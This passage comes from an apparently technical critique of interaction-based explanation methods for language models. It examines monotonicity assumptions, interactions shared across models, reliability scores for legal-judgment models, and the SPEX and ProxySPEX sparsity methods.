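Monotonicity may also change during training. Before fine-tuning, a model may assign the first token of the desired response a lower probability with the prompt visible than with it masked, so the curve ends below zero. After 1,000 steps, the same prompt may give a rising curve. The proof would then apply to the later checkpoint but not the earlier one. Counts of removed and new interactions are still valid measurements, but a change in the count should not be attributed to the model becoming more "sparse in theory". Anyone repeating the study could plot the share of monotone prompts next to the interaction count at each checkpoint.

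### Interactions that different models share

Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models in June 2026, using ten words from each prompt. An interaction is shared if it is salient in both models with the same sign. For each prompt, the models had 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 that were not shared. The shared ones were stronger on average, involved fewer words and cancelled each other out less.

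If two models each had 80 salient interactions scattered at random among the 2,046 candidates, about three would coincide by chance, and one or two of those would have the same sign. The expected number is somewhat higher if both models favour small groups of words. So two shared interactions could easily be due to chance, but 22 are far more than chance would explain.

The study's main result is that shared interactions account for between 60.99% and 77.46% of the prediction in newer models such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B. A figure caption describes this share as more than two thirds, which is wrong for the lower end of the range. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on common patterns.

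The measure adds up the effects within each group before taking absolute values, so cancellation among the unshared effects raises the share. Suppose the shared effects add up to 3, and the others are +10 and −9. The share is 3/(3 + 1) = 75%, although the shared interactions have only 14% of the total strength. The published range is therefore compatible with models whose interactions mostly differ, as long as the differences cancel on the intact input. On masked inputs, where only some of the effects are active, the differences could matter a great deal.

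Lou and colleagues did not test monotonicity either. Failures are probably rarer here than in the prompt-sensitivity study, because this study chose a target token that ranks high in both models. But the target depends on the pair, so a model's curve for the same prompt can rise when the model is paired with Phi-4 and fall when it is paired with Falcon-7B. Whether the assumption holds therefore has to be recorded for each model in each pair.

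If only one of the two models is monotone on a prompt, the shared interactions are still shared, but Lou and colleagues' interpretation of the non-shared interactions as noise is less certain. A falling curve is a reason to examine those interactions before accepting that interpretation, because negative effects can also come from a word that correctly counts against the target.

### Legal judgments

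*Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published at ICLR, makes the most serious practical claims of these studies. An earlier version, titled *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, tests two general models and two legal ones on English and Chinese cases, with 100 cases per task. Two senior legal experts chose ten phrases in each case. Then 16 experts and volunteers marked each phrase as relevant to the judgment, irrelevant, or forbidden, for example because it describes somebody else's actions.

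An AND interaction counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. An OR interaction counts as reliable in proportion to its share of relevant phrases. By this measure, more than half of the interaction strength was unreliable, even when the judgment was correct. Roughly 60% or more of the strength cancelled out, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues measured for ordinary sentences.

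In one case, Andy bites Charlie, and Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. The legal model SaulLM-7B correctly predicted "Assault" for Andy, but "with a shovel" on its own raised the score for "Assault" by 0.93, and "death" lowered it by 1.04. Only 41.5% of the interaction strength was reliable.

That percentage should be compared with a baseline. Four of the ten phrases in this case were relevant, two were irrelevant and four were forbidden. If a model gave every phrase the same effect and had no other interactions, its reliable share would be 40%. If it had only AND pairs of equal strength, the share would be 31%, and with all possible AND groups at equal strength it would be 6%. SaulLM did about as well as a model that weighs every phrase equally, which is a poor result for this case. But if eight of the ten phrases had been relevant, that equal-weight model would have scored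 80%. "More than half unreliable" is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many phrases of each type the cases contained.

The measure also penalises corrections. Suppose "with a shovel" adds 0.9 by itself, and a second interaction subtracts 0.9 once the phrase that attributes the blow to Bob is visible. The model's output then correctly reflects who held the shovel, but both interactions contain a forbidden phrase, so together they add 1.8 to the unreliable strength.

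The paper cites the 2024 proof for the claim that only about n^p interactions have considerable effects, and gives p as usually 1.5 to 2.0. It omits the δ in the proof's bound and the bound's dependence on cancellation, and its range for p is higher than the one Ren and colleagues measured. The faithfulness checks it describes concern sparsity and matching. The paper also uses learned baseline values, which themselves favour sparse results.

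Curves can be expected to fall in legal cases, because these contain evidence on both sides. The five single-phrase AND effects that the paper quotes for SaulLM add up to +0.88. Without the mistaken 0.93 for the shovel, they would add up to −0.05. Correcting that error could make the curve more likely to fall at the start, so a more accurate model might do worse on the monotonicity check.

The paper's strongest result for a court or a regulator does not depend on interactions. When the researchers changed a robbery victim's occupation from "a judge" to "a volunteer", SaulLM's answer changed from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned". The interactions suggest where to look for such a bias (one interaction that included the occupation dropped from 0.22 to 0.06), but the changed answer shows that the bias exists, regardless of the curve's shape.

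### How to report prompts that are not monotone

None of the four studies would have to discard its results if some prompts failed the check. Discarding those prompts would do more harm, because the remaining sample would contain fewer negations, corrections and conflicting facts, which are often why a prediction needs explaining.

It is better to keep every prompt and describe the two groups separately. For example, a report might state that 83 of 100 prompts were monotone, that the largest fall in each of the other 17 had a median of 0.4 log-odds units, and that the monotone group had 60 salient interactions and the non-monotone group 85 at the same threshold. It should also state how accurately the retained interactions reproduce all the masked scores in each group. If the 85 interactions reproduce them almost perfectly, the explanation is adequate for the non-monotone prompts without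 any theorem.

A study that compares interaction counts across templates, checkpoints or models should report the pass rate on the monotonicity test for each one, because a difference in counts could come from a few prompts that changed from monotone to non-monotone. It should also not cite the sparsity proof for prompts that fail the test.

### Methods that assume sparsity directly

*SPEX* and its successor assume from the start that only a limited number of interactions matter, so they don't need to run the model on all 2ⁿ masked inputs. They make no claim about the average-output curve. *SPEX* handles about 1,000 input variables, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods.

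It does so by describing the output with a different set of functions, called Fourier terms. Each term belongs to a group of variables and equals +1 if an even number of them are visible and −1 if an odd number are. Any function of the masks is a weighted sum of these terms. If only a few weights are large, decoding methods developed to correct errors in transmitted data can find them from a carefully designed sample of masks.

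*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adds a second assumption, that the important interactions are hierarchical, so when a large group matters, some of its smaller subgroups usually matter too. The method fits a set of small decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees.

On long-text tasks, *SPEX* reconstructed model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each variable separately. *ProxySPEX* reports a similar 20% advantage over such methods while using about a tenth as many model runs as *SPEX*, which requires tens of thousands.

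These figures are independent evidence of sparse structure because a method that samples masks can be tested on masks it has never seen. If the outputs had no such structure, a short list of interactions fitted to one sample would predict the outputs on other masks badly. The AND-OR procedure can't be tested this way when it has used all 1,024 masks. The advantage over single-variable scores also shows that interactions account for a real part of the output in long texts, where nobody has measured an average-output curve.

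The evidence doesn't apply directly to AND interactions, because a function with few Fourier terms can have many AND interactions, and vice versa. Parity over ten variables has 1,023 non-zero AND effects and a zigzag curve, but only two Fourier terms, one of them a constant. Fourier sparsity therefore doesn't require a monotone curve. Conversely, a single AND over ten variables has 1,024 Fourier terms, each with a weight of magnitude about 0.001.

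A Fourier method could miss an AND of ten variables and lose almost no accuracy on average, because random masking leaves all ten visible in only one of every 1,024 masks. But its reconstruction would be wrong on the unmasked input, which is the one the user wants explained. A separate check of the reconstruction on that input takes one model run.

Random masks also provide little evidence about monotonicity. If each of 1,000 variables has an even chance of being visible, more than 99% of the masks show between 450 and 550 of them. An analyst could calculate a complete average-output curve from the fitted terms, but the curve would be an extrapolation outside that range. To measure the whole curve, the analyst would have to unmask the variables in random orders, which takes about 1,000 model runs per order, or fewer if the variables are first merged into ten or twenty sections.
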